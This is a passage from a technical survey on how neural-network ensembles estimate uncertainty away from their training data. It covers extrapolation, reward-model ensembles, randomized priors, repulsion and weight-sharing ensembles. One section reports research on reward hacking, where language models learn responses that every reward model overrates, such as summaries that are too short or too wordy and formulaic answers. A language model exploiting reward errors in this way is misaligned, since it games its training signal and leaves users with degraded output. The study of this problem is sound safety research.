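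Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the same happens with any number of inputs and layers. The units divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. Every region is convex, so a straight path that leaves one never comes back to it. A straight path that continues outwards forever must therefore enter some region and stay there, and beyond that point the network's output changes linearly along the path.

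Smooth activation functions behave similarly. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the curve y = x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the predictions of a network with GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU, settled into nearly straight lines, with a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

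### Regression: the error outgrows the spread

Let t be the distance beyond the last training input in some direction. Once no more units switch on or off, member m predicts aₘ + bₘt. Suppose the true function is flat at zero, all members start near zero at the edge of the data, and their slopes average −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At distance 10 the average prediction is about −10, so the error is about 10. The spread, measured as a standard deviation so that it has the same units as the error, is about 1. At distance 100 the error is about 100 and the spread about 10.

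The spread does grow with distance, as the usual argument predicts, but it is always a tenth of the error. In general, the ratio of spread to error settles at

s / |b̄ − β|

where s is the standard deviation of the members' slopes, b̄ is their average slope and β is the slope of the true function. The user can compute s and b̄ but doesn't know β. If the true slope were also −1.0, the same spread of 1 at distance 10 would be far too large. No single correction factor works in both cases.

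If the true function curves, the ratio of spread to error keeps falling with distance from the training data. A member that fits y = x² up to x = 3 and continues along the tangent predicts 6x − 9, which is wrong by (x − 3)². With the same variation in slopes as before, the spread at x = 13 is 1 and the error is 100.

The noise variance that each member learns cannot reliably compensate for too little spread between members far from the data. If a member outputs the natural logarithm of the variance, that output also becomes a straight line far from the data. If the line falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, the predicted variance at distance 10 is less than 1% of its value at the edge of the data. If it rises by 0.5, the variance is about 150 times as large. The slope depends on how the network fitted the noise near the edge, which has little to do with how wrong the predicted mean will be farther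 out.

ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true function is linear beyond the training data. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on y = |x| over an interval containing zero extrapolates with almost no error, because |x| is made of two straight lines.

### What the ratio was in experiments

Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles on a function of two inputs, r⁻², where r is the distance from the origin. They report the ratio of the members' disagreement to the ensemble's error, which is near 1 when the spread is about the right size. At distances that the training data did not cover, an ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42 and a ratio of 0.09, so the disagreement was only about 0.2. They give the explanation derived above, that every ReLU member continues in a straight line in the same direction.

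They compared this with an ensemble whose members receive only r, so their predictions cannot depend on the angle. At unseen angles its error hardly changed, from 0.049 to 0.046, and the ratio rose from 1.78 to 1.85, so the spread was somewhat too large. At unseen distances its error was 4.88, about twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and its disagreement was again unreliable. Building the symmetry into the networks removed the errors from the angle but not those from the distance.

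In a second test, six networks learned sin(x² + y²) from 1,200 points in a quarter ring between r = 1 and r = 2.2, then predicted the function out to r = 4. The errors were above 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The ratio was about 0.23.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that the spread ranked these inputs backwards. The function repeats every 2π in x² + y², so anyone who knew the formula could work out 56.3% of the distant values from the training data. The ensemble's disagreement averaged 0.78 on those inputs and 0.57 on the rest. But the networks had not learned the formula, and their error was also slightly higher on those inputs (4.43 against 4.21). Those inputs were also farther from the training data on average, so the spread rose with distance there. The ranking was roughly right for judging the ensemble's own predictions, and the main problem was that the spread was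 about four times too small.

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is a milder problem in physical simulations of cars. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of fastback cars, then tested them on two other body styles. On estate cars, the error in predicted pressure was 34.6% higher than on fastbacks, but the spread was only 10.8% higher. The spread still separated estates from fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.883. On notchbacks, which look more like fastbacks, the error rose by 3.7% and the spread by 0.7%, and the AUROC was 0.562, close to chance.

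The raw spread was also about a third of the typical error, even on fastbacks. After the engineers multiplied it by factors between 2.61 and 3.44, which they had fitted on other fastbacks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 94.7% of the true values on both new body styles. This suggests that a correction factor can still work after a small change in the inputs, although it doesn't work in the straight-line example.

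Averaging five networks lowered the relative pressure error on estates from 0.304 to 0.280. For drag, which engineers compute by adding up the forces over the whole surface, the ensemble's error was 0.099, compared with 0.097 for its first member. Averaging reduces errors that differ between members, so the members' drag errors probably had much in common. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that no case-by-case uncertainty score can rank a bias of this kind.

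### Classification: the disagreement disappears

A classifier's logits also eventually become linear, but its probabilities level off as they approach 0 or 1. For example, five members might all be undecided between two classes at one point, with margins (the gaps between the two logits) that grow by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 per unit of distance from it.

| Distance | Standard deviation of the margins | Probability from the least confident member | Mutual information (nats) |
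|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.0042 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.982 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.9997 | 0.00006 |

The members' margins move steadily apart with distance, but the mutual information peaks between distances 2 and 3 and then falls to almost zero. Any margin above 6.9 gives a probability above 0.999, so members with margins of 8 and 12 predict almost the same probability. In regression the spread grows with distance, but here the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are both close to zero far from the training data.

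Hein and colleagues proved the single-network version of this result. As an input is scaled up, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class tends to 1 in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the final region. A normally trained network almost certainly meets this condition. They also point out that the usual way to calibrate a classifier, dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature, does not help. In the example, a temperature of 2 only moves the probabilities from distance 10 out to distance 20.

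Radial basis function networks, by contrast, have logits that are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from the data, every bump is close to zero, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities. An ensemble of such networks would therefore have high average member entropy on an unfamiliar input, but its mutual information would stay low.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the argument to ensembles in *Know Your Limits*. They scaled up a single feature instead of the whole input because, in medical records, one measurement can be extreme while the others stay normal. If every logit responds to that feature, the summed variance, entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as the feature grows. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) restates the theorem and also concludes that this convergence affects every method that combines several ReLU classifiers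 in this way.

The theorem shows that the uncertainty eventually stops changing, but it can settle at a high value. If one of five members ends up certain of a different class from the other four, the final mutual information is 0.50 nats, which a detector would easily flag. Detection fails when all members end up certain of the same class. This is likely where the training data place an input clearly on one side of every member's decision boundary, because all members then tend to extend that side outwards.

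The theorems also need inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Networks with many input dimensions may behave differently. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Katie Kang and co-authors (2024), in which the predictions of image and language networks on eight shifted datasets moved towards a single constant as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input, which for a classifier trained on equally common classes means nearly equal probabilities for every class. If all members revert to the same constant, their spread is again zero, but the average member entropy is high. This would fit the results on ImageNet, where many unfamiliar photographs had high member entropy and little mutual information.

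### Reward models that make the same mistake

Shared errors do more damage when an optimizer searches for them. Developers often fit language models to human preferences with a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly, including any that the reward model overrates. Researchers call exploiting these errors reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could help, since its members may not all overrate the same response.

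Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the effects of pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy on the preference data five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes. On test data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

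Eisenstein and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy also overrated that response, while models fine-tuned from other copies scored it significantly lower. The gap persisted in larger models. On two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, two reward models from different pretrained copies gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

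As reinforcement learning moved the responses farther from the preference data, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank them, especially when they came from separately pretrained copies. The spread therefore did respond to the shift. Ensembles of five models also produced better results than single models, and ensembles drawn from five pretrained copies did better than those drawn from one. But some errors persisted with every ensemble. Summaries became too short when the summarizer was trained for factual consistency and too wordy when it was trained for summary quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats.

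One of the tested scoring rules subtracts the members' standard deviation from their mean, to penalize disagreement. In an invented example, five members all give one response a score of 2, although its true value is 0. They give another response scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and its true value is 1.5. The first response keeps its score of 2, while the second drops from 1.5 to 0.8. The penalty lowers the scores of responses that only some members overrate, but the language model can still learn to produce responses that all of them overrate.

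Disagreement between reward models can also be meaningless. The training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. If these constants differ between members, the members will seem to disagree about every response. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

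Earlier results were mixed. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022 that reward ensembles did not help, and suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Thomas Coste and co-authors were more optimistic in 2023, but they used computer-generated preferences. The experiment with 25 models supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion.

According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later researchers reduced the computing resources needed by giving one network several output layers, or by training a small set of added weights (LoRA) for each member. The LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. Other researchers averaged the weights of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the LoRA and weight-averaging methods they know of vary only the fine-tuning, so these ensembles lack the variation between pretrained copies that helped most in their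 own experiment.

### Why members share their errors

Architecture limits the functions that members can represent outside the data. ReLU networks cannot follow a parabola indefinitely, whatever their seeds. Mixing architectures adds spread, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an ensemble consisted of the GELU network that predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and the sigmoid network that levelled off near 20. Their standard deviation would be about 540, and their average would be wrong by more than 39,000.

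The training data cause shared errors even when the architecture is suitable. Suppose the true function is flat at zero and the last two training inputs are 0.5 apart. Noise has made the last label 0.5 too low, while the other label is correct. Every member that fits both labels has an average slope of −1.0 between them, and members that continue at this slope will be wrong by about 10 at distance 10. Another sample of labels would have tilted the members differently, so this error is part of the data variance. It grows with distance but does not appear in the spread. Similarly, if the people who compared summaries tended to prefer long ones, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length.

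Pretrained features are a separate cause of agreement. In the experiment with 25 reward models, all had the same architecture and learned from the same preferences, but models from different pretrained copies disagreed more than models from the same copy. Sharing a pretrained copy must therefore have hidden some of the error. Using different copies still leaves some error hidden, because the copies share the T5 design, a web corpus and the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a related experiment by Yuntao Bai and co-authors, who trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data. The two models' scores drifted apart as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think this gap may understate the reward hacking, because both reward models had learned from the same pretraining data.

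### When the spread does rise with distance

In regression, the spread usually rises with distance from the training data, because the members almost never extrapolate with identical slopes. The spread is then a reasonable signal that an input is far away, but not of how wrong the prediction is.

In classification, the spread stays high far from the training data in directions that lie between the members' decision boundaries. For example, if each member separates two classes on a plane with a straight line at a slightly different angle, the lines fan out from the data. Some members confidently assign an input between two of these lines to one class, while others confidently assign it to the other. The gap between the lines widens with distance but covers the same range of directions, so very far from the data the spread depends on an input's direction and hardly at all on its distance. Ulmer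 and Cinà likewise treat decision boundaries as exceptions to their account of uniform certainty.

The spread can also rise because training explicitly pushes the members apart. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that learn in simulation. The ensemble consists of critics, networks that predict the robot's future reward. An extra loss term pushes each critic away from its training target in simulations with altered physics, so the critics disagree there. The method classifies a real environment as unfamiliar if the critics' variance on a small sample of its data exceeds a threshold.

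They also claim that the true future reward changes at least in proportion to the change in physics, and conclude that the ensemble variance will reliably detect the change. This does not follow, because a change in the true reward only makes the critics wrong, and they could all be wrong by the same amount. Any rise in variance comes from the extra loss term, and the training does not ensure that the variance will rise for changes unlike the simulated ones.

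## Training methods that make members disagree away from the data

Ensemble members trained in the ordinary way tend to extrapolate from the training data in the same way, so researchers have looked for ways to make them disagree where there are no labels. Some methods give each member its own random assumption about the function, which training corrects only near the labeled inputs. Others add a term to the loss that rewards disagreement.

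### Randomized prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a second network to each member. This network, the prior function pₖ, keeps its random starting weights throughout training. Member k predicts f(x) + pₖ(x), and training adjusts only f, to minimise

Σ (ỹᵢ − f(xᵢ) − pₖ(xᵢ))²

Here ỹᵢ is the label plus fresh random noise, or a label from a bootstrap sample. At the training inputs, f learns to cancel the prior function and fit the label, so the members agree. Elsewhere, f is not trained to cancel the prior function, and whatever remains of it differs between members.

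Osband and his colleagues show the need for such methods on a problem with eleven training inputs, evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The label is 0 at the first ten inputs and 5 at the last. An ordinary ensemble of small networks fitted the labels exactly and had almost no spread anywhere. A bootstrap ensemble had a wide spread to the right of the data but almost none to the left, because every resampled dataset had only zero labels on that side.

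To see what prior functions add on the left, suppose three members have the priors

p(x) = w · max(0, x + 2), with w = −0.5, 0 and 0.5

Between −1 and 0.8 the prior is w(x + 2), so f learns −w(x + 2) to match the zero labels. If f continues to the left in a straight line, as ReLU networks tend to do, the two parts cancel as far as x = −2. Left of that point the prior is zero, so the member predicts −w(x + 2). At x = −4 the three members predict −1, 0 and 1, and the spread is 0.67. The labels did not affect this number. Doubling the priors would quadruple it, and priors with no bend to the left of the data would make it zero.

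If the model is linear in its weights and the prior and noise are Gaussian, an ensemble member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior when it is trained on noisy labels and penalised for moving away from its own random draw from the prior. For example, suppose the model is y = θx, the only training example is x = 1 and y = 2, the noise variance is 1, and the prior on θ has mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior then has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Each member draws a weight θ̃ from the prior and a label ỹ from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, then minimises (ỹ − θ)² + (θ − θ̃)². The solution is (ỹ + θ̃)/2, which has the same mean and variance as the posterior, since (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

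The main experiments are in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they earn a reward. In one game the agent takes N steps. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and the agent earns the reward only if every step is to the right. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts. Osband and colleagues tried games with N between 5 and 60, using ensembles of 20 networks. Only the ensembles with prior functions learned the larger games, and their learning time grew roughly as N³. This shows that the added disagreement helped exploration, but not that the spread matched the error.

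### Anchored ensembles

A random assumption can also enter through the weights. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw a random set of weights for each member, called its anchor, and penalise the member for moving away from it. In regression the loss is

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (1/N) Σ (σ²/τ²)(θ − θ_anchor)²

The first sum runs over the N training examples and the second over the weights. σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the prior variance of the weights. Ordinary weight decay is the same penalty with every anchor at zero, so it pulls all members towards one solution.

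Suppose a ReLU unit is off at every training input and switches on only farther out. Its output weight has no effect on the training error, so the penalty pulls it all the way to its anchor. Such weights keep their full prior variance, but weights that the data constrain end up with too little variance. In the example with y = θx, all anchored members are trained on the same label, 2, so they end at (2 + θ̃)/2, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Pearce and colleagues prove that the variance is generally too small, and argue that neural networks have many weights for which it is nearly right.

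One study trained ensembles of five networks on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and counted how often the averaged prediction gave a class at least 90% probability.

| Five networks with | Accuracy | Confident on CIFAR-10 photographs | Confident on handwritten digits | Confident on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 89.0% | 30.1% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Weight decay towards zero | 87.8% | 11.5% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
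| Anchors | 88.0% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

Anchoring made the ensemble less confident on all three kinds of unfamiliar image, but accuracy was one point lower than with no penalty. On images closer to the training data, it did slightly worse than weight decay (45.2% against 42.9%). The averaged prediction can also become less confident because each member is less certain, so these figures don't prove that the spread rose.

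Osband and colleagues had tried something similar in the game with N choices. They pulled each member's weights back towards their starting values and found little benefit. They suspect that a penalty on a very large number of weights controls the network's output only weakly. Pearce and colleagues draw the anchors separately from the starting weights, which worked better in their experiments.

### The NTK correction

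For very wide networks, we can calculate exactly how much randomness an ordinary ensemble lacks. The neural tangent kernel Θ is the sum of K, the covariance of the untrained outputs, and a contribution from the weights before the last layer. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) point out that the starting function has no variance to match this second part, so the trained ensemble does not correspond to any Bayesian posterior. They add the missing variance to the starting function.

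Each member predicts f(x) + δ(x), where

δ(x) = φ(x) · θ*

φ(x) is the gradient of the member's output with respect to its starting weights. θ* is a second random draw of the weights, with the last layer's entries set to zero. Like a prior function, δ stays fixed during training. At infinite width it is independent of the starting function and has covariance Θ − K, so the sum starts with covariance Θ. After training, the members are samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process with that covariance.

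In the earlier example with one training input, K was 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, while Θ was 2 and 0.6. The covariance of δ is therefore 1 and 0.1. Training gives the label at the training input a weight of 0.3, so the part of δ that survives at x has variance

1 − 2(0.3)(0.1) + (0.3)²(1) = 1.03

Adding this to the ordinary ensemble's 0.79 gives the posterior variance, 1.82. The mean prediction is still 0.6. The surviving part of δ is independent of everything else, so it can only add to the variance. He and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the corrected ensemble's variance is never smaller than the ordinary ensemble's.

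The correction adds very little computation or memory. In experiments with networks of ordinary width, the corrected ensembles closely matched the exact posterior where it was available, and they beat standard ensembles in several tests on unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee covers squared error and noiseless labels. For noisy labels, He and colleagues add noise to the labels and penalise the weights, as Osband and colleagues do.

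### Repulsion between members

Members can also push one another apart during training. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) moves the weights wᵢ of member i in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − R(∇k(wᵢ, w₁), …, ∇k(wᵢ, w_M))

The first term improves the fit to the data D and to a prior. The function k measures how similar two members are, for instance exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h), and R combines the gradients of k across the members. A step against the gradient of k moves a member away from its neighbours. With a suitable repulsion strength, the members converge to the Bayesian posterior.

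Networks with quite different weights can compute the same function, so repulsion between weights may leave the predictions unchanged. For this reason, *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024), a study of networks that replace slow physics calculations, compares the members' outputs on a batch of inputs instead. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists learned features and input gradients as two other places to apply repulsion. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies repulsion to the outputs of networks that separate real astronomical detections from false ones, to keep accurate members from clustering around one solution.

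For two outputs a distance d apart, this kernel gives a push of (2d/h) exp(−d²/h). With h = 1, the push is 0.20 at a distance of 0.1, 0.86 at 0.7 and 0.0007 at 3. Repulsion therefore separates members that are close but has almost no effect on members that are far apart, which keeps the spread from growing without limit.

The physics study compares the members' outputs on batches of training inputs. It therefore pushes the members apart where the labels are already pulling them together, and any effect far from the data is indirect. A method meant to raise the spread far from the data probably has to use inputs from there.

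### Rewarding disagreement on synthetic inputs

Maximizing Overall Diversity (MOD) does this with random inputs. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, train all members together to minimise

L_in − γ L_out

L_in is the usual loss on the training data. L_out is the variance of the members' predicted means, averaged over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs. The method uses the uniform distribution because nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be. This distribution provably has the smallest worst-case KL divergence from the alternatives. The user sets γ, the weight on L_out, to the largest value that doesn't worsen the loss on held-out familiar data.

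Jain and colleagues tested MOD on 38 datasets that record how strongly a protein binds to short DNA sequences. For each dataset, they trained four small networks on 300 sequences and tested them on the 10% of sequences that bound most strongly, which they had kept out of training. The average log loss on these sequences was 0.749 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.715 with MOD, which did better on 26 of the 38 datasets. Rewarding disagreement only at the training inputs gave 0.733, which supports rewarding it at other inputs.

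On familiar sequences the ordinary ensemble's loss was −0.427, so MOD closed only about 3% of the gap in loss between familiar and unfamiliar sequences. It closed about 12% of the gap in a second test, in which networks trained on 2,000 photographs of men predicted the ages of people older than any in the training set. Performance on familiar data improved slightly in both tests.

Danesh and colleagues use altered simulations in place of random inputs. For a critic Q with training target T, the loss on ordinary simulations is (Q − T)², and the loss on altered ones is

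λ exp(−(Q − T)² / (2δ²))

They adjust λ so that this term makes up about 10% of the total loss, and set δ to 0.01. The term falls to about 1% of its maximum once a critic misses its target by 0.03, so the critics only have to be slightly wrong. The formula doesn't compare the critics with one another, so the variance rises only if their errors differ in size or direction, which different seeds presumably cause.

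In a simulated four-legged robot whose mass varied, the critics' variance separated familiar masses from unfamiliar ones at all three stages of training, while rival methods did so inconsistently. The researchers then tried the method on a real walking robot, using ten recordings of a safe controller as test data. After training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, the variance was above the threshold, so they did not deploy the new controller. They widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, and the variance fell below an updated threshold. With this approved controller, the robot walked on three surfaces with a 3 kg load without failing. The trial did not include the rejected controller, so it doesn't show that the rejected one would have failed.

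### Does the forced spread match the error?

These methods add spread through choices made before the error is known. In the example with three priors, the spread at x = −4 is 0.67 whether the true function stays at zero or drops by 10. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) accurately describes the fixed networks as the source of uncertainty, and relying on them is also the methods' weakness.

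The same is true of MOD. At a random input far from the data, only the smoothness of the networks limits how far the reward for disagreement can push their predictions apart. If the predictions must lie between 0 and 1, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, and a large enough γ will drive it towards that limit whether the average prediction is good or bad. The rule for choosing γ does not help, because it depends only on how much disagreement is possible without hurting performance on the familiar data.

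Bayesians can reply that labels alone never determine a function where there are no labels, so any uncertainty there has to come from an assumption. An ordinary ensemble also makes one, through its architecture and starting weights. A prior function makes the assumption explicit and lets the user change its scale. Good priors seem to help. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that adding prior functions was crucial for beating ordinary ensembles at predicting several labels jointly. But its prior functions came from the same random process that generated the data, which few users can arrange.

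Without such knowledge, the user has to tune the scale of the priors. When Osband and colleagues trained an agent to swing up and balance a pole, the agent gave up and stood still if the priors were too small, while the influence of larger priors took longer to fade. In reinforcement learning, the agent can discover its mistake by acting. Someone with a fixed dataset gets no such feedback about unfamiliar inputs, so I think the objection is strongest in ordinary prediction.

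### The cost in accuracy

Forcing members to disagree can also make an ensemble's predictions worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers with extra loss terms that rewarded or penalised disagreement on the training data. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks, such as ResNet-8, but consistently harmed ensembles of larger networks, such as ResNet-18. Penalising disagreement did not harm the ensembles of larger networks and sometimes helped them.

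They attribute this to the many confident, correct predictions that large networks make. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's log loss is 0.010 nats. Neither probability can rise much, so the members can disagree substantially only if one falls. At 0.999 and 0.90, the members' average loss rises to 0.053, and averaging their predictions reduces it only to 0.052. By contrast, if both start at 0.5, they can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the averaged prediction.

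Mixing different architectures adds disagreement without making the members worse. But in more than 1,000 ensembles built from 304 networks, Abe and colleagues found that the gains from mixing were slight compared with those from using better networks, even though better networks disagreed less.

These experiments cover only classification accuracy and disagreement at the training inputs. They do not test methods that push members' weights, features or gradients apart, or that reward disagreement at inputs far from the data, where there may be no confident, correct predictions to spoil. MOD's results on familiar data are consistent with this defence, but its networks were small, and small networks are the ones that benefit from forced disagreement anyway. It is therefore still unclear whether MOD would harm a large classifier.

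### Measuring distance instead

If uncertainty only needs to grow with distance from the data, a user could measure that distance directly in the features of a single network, without changing its predictions. One variant of MOD comes close to this by weighting each random input by its distance from the five nearest training examples in the batch. It did no better than plain MOD on the strongly binding DNA sequences (0.723 against 0.715).

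Osband and colleagues argue that distance from the data is a poor guide to uncertainty when the model has learned something that carries over to new inputs. If a user knows that y = θx and has a thousand accurate labels for x between 0 and 1, the prediction at x = 10 is nearly certain, but a distance score would flag it as uncertain. With d input features, a method that counts visits needs roughly 1/εᵈ measurements to cover the space to within ε, while a linear model needs roughly d. For ten features and ε = 0.1, the counting method needs about ten billion measurements and the linear model about ten. In the game with N choices, a bonus for rarely visited states did much worse than prior functions, even with exact visit counts.

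The argument assumes the linear model is correct. If the true relationship bends between 1 and 10, the model's prediction at x = 10 is wrong but has low uncertainty, and the distance score is safer to rely on.

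## Cheaper ensembles that share weights in one network

A deep ensemble with M members takes M times as much training, storage and computation as a single network. A ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 has 11.17 million weights, so an ensemble of four has 44.7 million. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), training one such network took 15 minutes and training four took 75 minutes. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) reports that classifying one image takes 0.56 billion multiply-add operations with one network and 2.22 billion with four. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) describes a case where this matters, a camera above a conveyor belt whose software must identify each part before the next one arrives, perhaps on a device with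 little memory.

Several methods save resources by letting the members share weights. Their effects on accuracy and on the spread need to be checked separately. In a deep ensemble the two are linked, because the improvement in the Brier score from averaging equals the summed variance. But sharing weights also changes the members themselves, so the predictions can become more accurate without the members disagreeing more, and vice versa.

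### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at every step and scales up the rest to compensate. Normally all units stay on after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposes to keep switching units off at test time, run the network several times on the same input, and treat the results as the predictions of different ensemble members. The members share every weight and differ only in which units are off, so the method adds no parameters, but each member needs its own pass through the network.

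Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several Gaussian processes. They reported considerably better log-likelihoods and squared errors than the best methods of the time. Those results concern prediction quality. The spread is harder to interpret, as a small example shows.

Take the model y = θx with a true θ of 2 and no label noise, and let dropout switch off the single input with probability 0.1. When the input stays on, dropout divides it by 0.9, which keeps the average prediction at θx. The expected squared error at x is

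(2x − θx)² + (0.1/0.9) θ²x²

The second term is the variance that dropout adds. The sum is lowest at θ = 1.8 for any x, so the fitted weight is the same with ten training examples as with ten million. At x = 1 the variance of the predictions is (0.1/0.9)(1.8)² = 0.36 in both cases, while the variance of a Bayesian posterior would shrink towards zero as examples accumulated. Lowering the dropout rate to 0.05 reduces the variance to 0.19.

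A real network can reduce this variance by spreading a prediction over more units, so the effect is usually less extreme. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly object that the dropout rate controls both the strength of the regularization and the size of the uncertainty. They add that the masks cover only the neighbourhood of one solution, while separately trained networks end at different solutions. Dropout therefore tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

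### BatchEnsemble

Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced a method that gives each member its own learned scaling of a common weight matrix, in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). Take a layer with n inputs and m outputs. All members share the m × n matrix W, and member i also has two short lists of numbers, rᵢ with one entry per output and sᵢ with one entry per input. Its weight from input b to output a is

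W[a, b] · rᵢ[a] · sᵢ[b]

In practice the program scales the inputs by sᵢ, multiplies them by W, and scales the outputs by rᵢ. The factors rᵢ[a] · sᵢ[b] form a matrix of rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one another.

BatchEnsemble repeats each batch of inputs M times, so all M members run in a single pass. This pass takes as much arithmetic as running a deep ensemble, 2.22 billion operations per image for four ResNet-18 members. BatchEnsemble saves memory, but it saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity for the larger batch.

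Rank-one factors limit how the members can differ. Suppose member B's weights are twice member A's from input 1 to output 1 and from input 2 to output 2, and equal to A's from input 1 to output 2 and from input 2 to output 1. Rank-one factors cannot produce this, because the ratios of B's weights to A's would have to satisfy 2 × 2 = 1 × 1. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble members can have are a vanishingly small part of those separate networks can have.

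The proof does not show that the members will agree, since even a small part of the space can contain very different functions. If the factors are positive and the units are ReLUs, scaling a unit's output by r and then by the next layer's s is the same as scaling it once by rs. Apart from biases and normalization, the members then differ only in the fixed factors that scale the shared network's inputs and hidden units. Dropout also scales inputs and hidden units, but by random factors.

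### MIMO, Packed-Ensembles and separate heads

Marton Havasi and co-authors tried to fit several independent networks inside one, without explicitly partitioning it, in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020). During training, their method, MIMO (multi-input multi-output), gives the network M images at once as input, drawn independently from the training set. The network has M outputs, and each must predict the label of its own image. The other images carry no information about that label, so training encourages each output to ignore them. At test time the user feeds in M copies of the same image and gets M predictions.

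The members share all the hidden layers, but each has its own input and output weights. With four members, this adds about 20,000 weights to the 11.17 million of a ResNet-18. However, the hidden layers have to accommodate all the members, and Thuy and Benoit report that Havasi and co-authors found three or four members usually worked best. Giving the members the same training image more often makes the predictions more accurate but less diverse.

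Packed-Ensembles, by Laurent and colleagues, shares no weights at all. It divides each layer into M separate groups of units, one per member, and runs all the groups in one pass. The members are ordinary independent networks but narrower. If the original layer has C inputs and C′ outputs, the packed layer has

M · (αC/M) · (αC′/M) / γ = α²CC′ / (Mγ)

weights, times the number of weights in each filter if the layer is a convolution. The user chooses α, which widens the members, and γ, which divides each member's layers into further groups. With γ = 1, an α of √M gives the same number of weights as one ordinary network, and an α of M gives a full deep ensemble.

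Another option is to give one network several output heads. The members share all the layers before the heads (the trunk) and differ only in their head weights. With 512 features and ten classes, a linear head has 5,130 parameters. The heads can also branch off at an earlier layer, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe the choice of branching point as a tradeoff between saving parameters and keeping the members diverse.

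The table gives the number of weights, excluding biases, that a four-member ensemble needs for one hidden layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. A single network needs 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights for that layer.

| Method | Members share | Members differ in | Weights in the layer | Arithmetic per input (one network = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | nothing | all weights | 1,048,576 | 4 |
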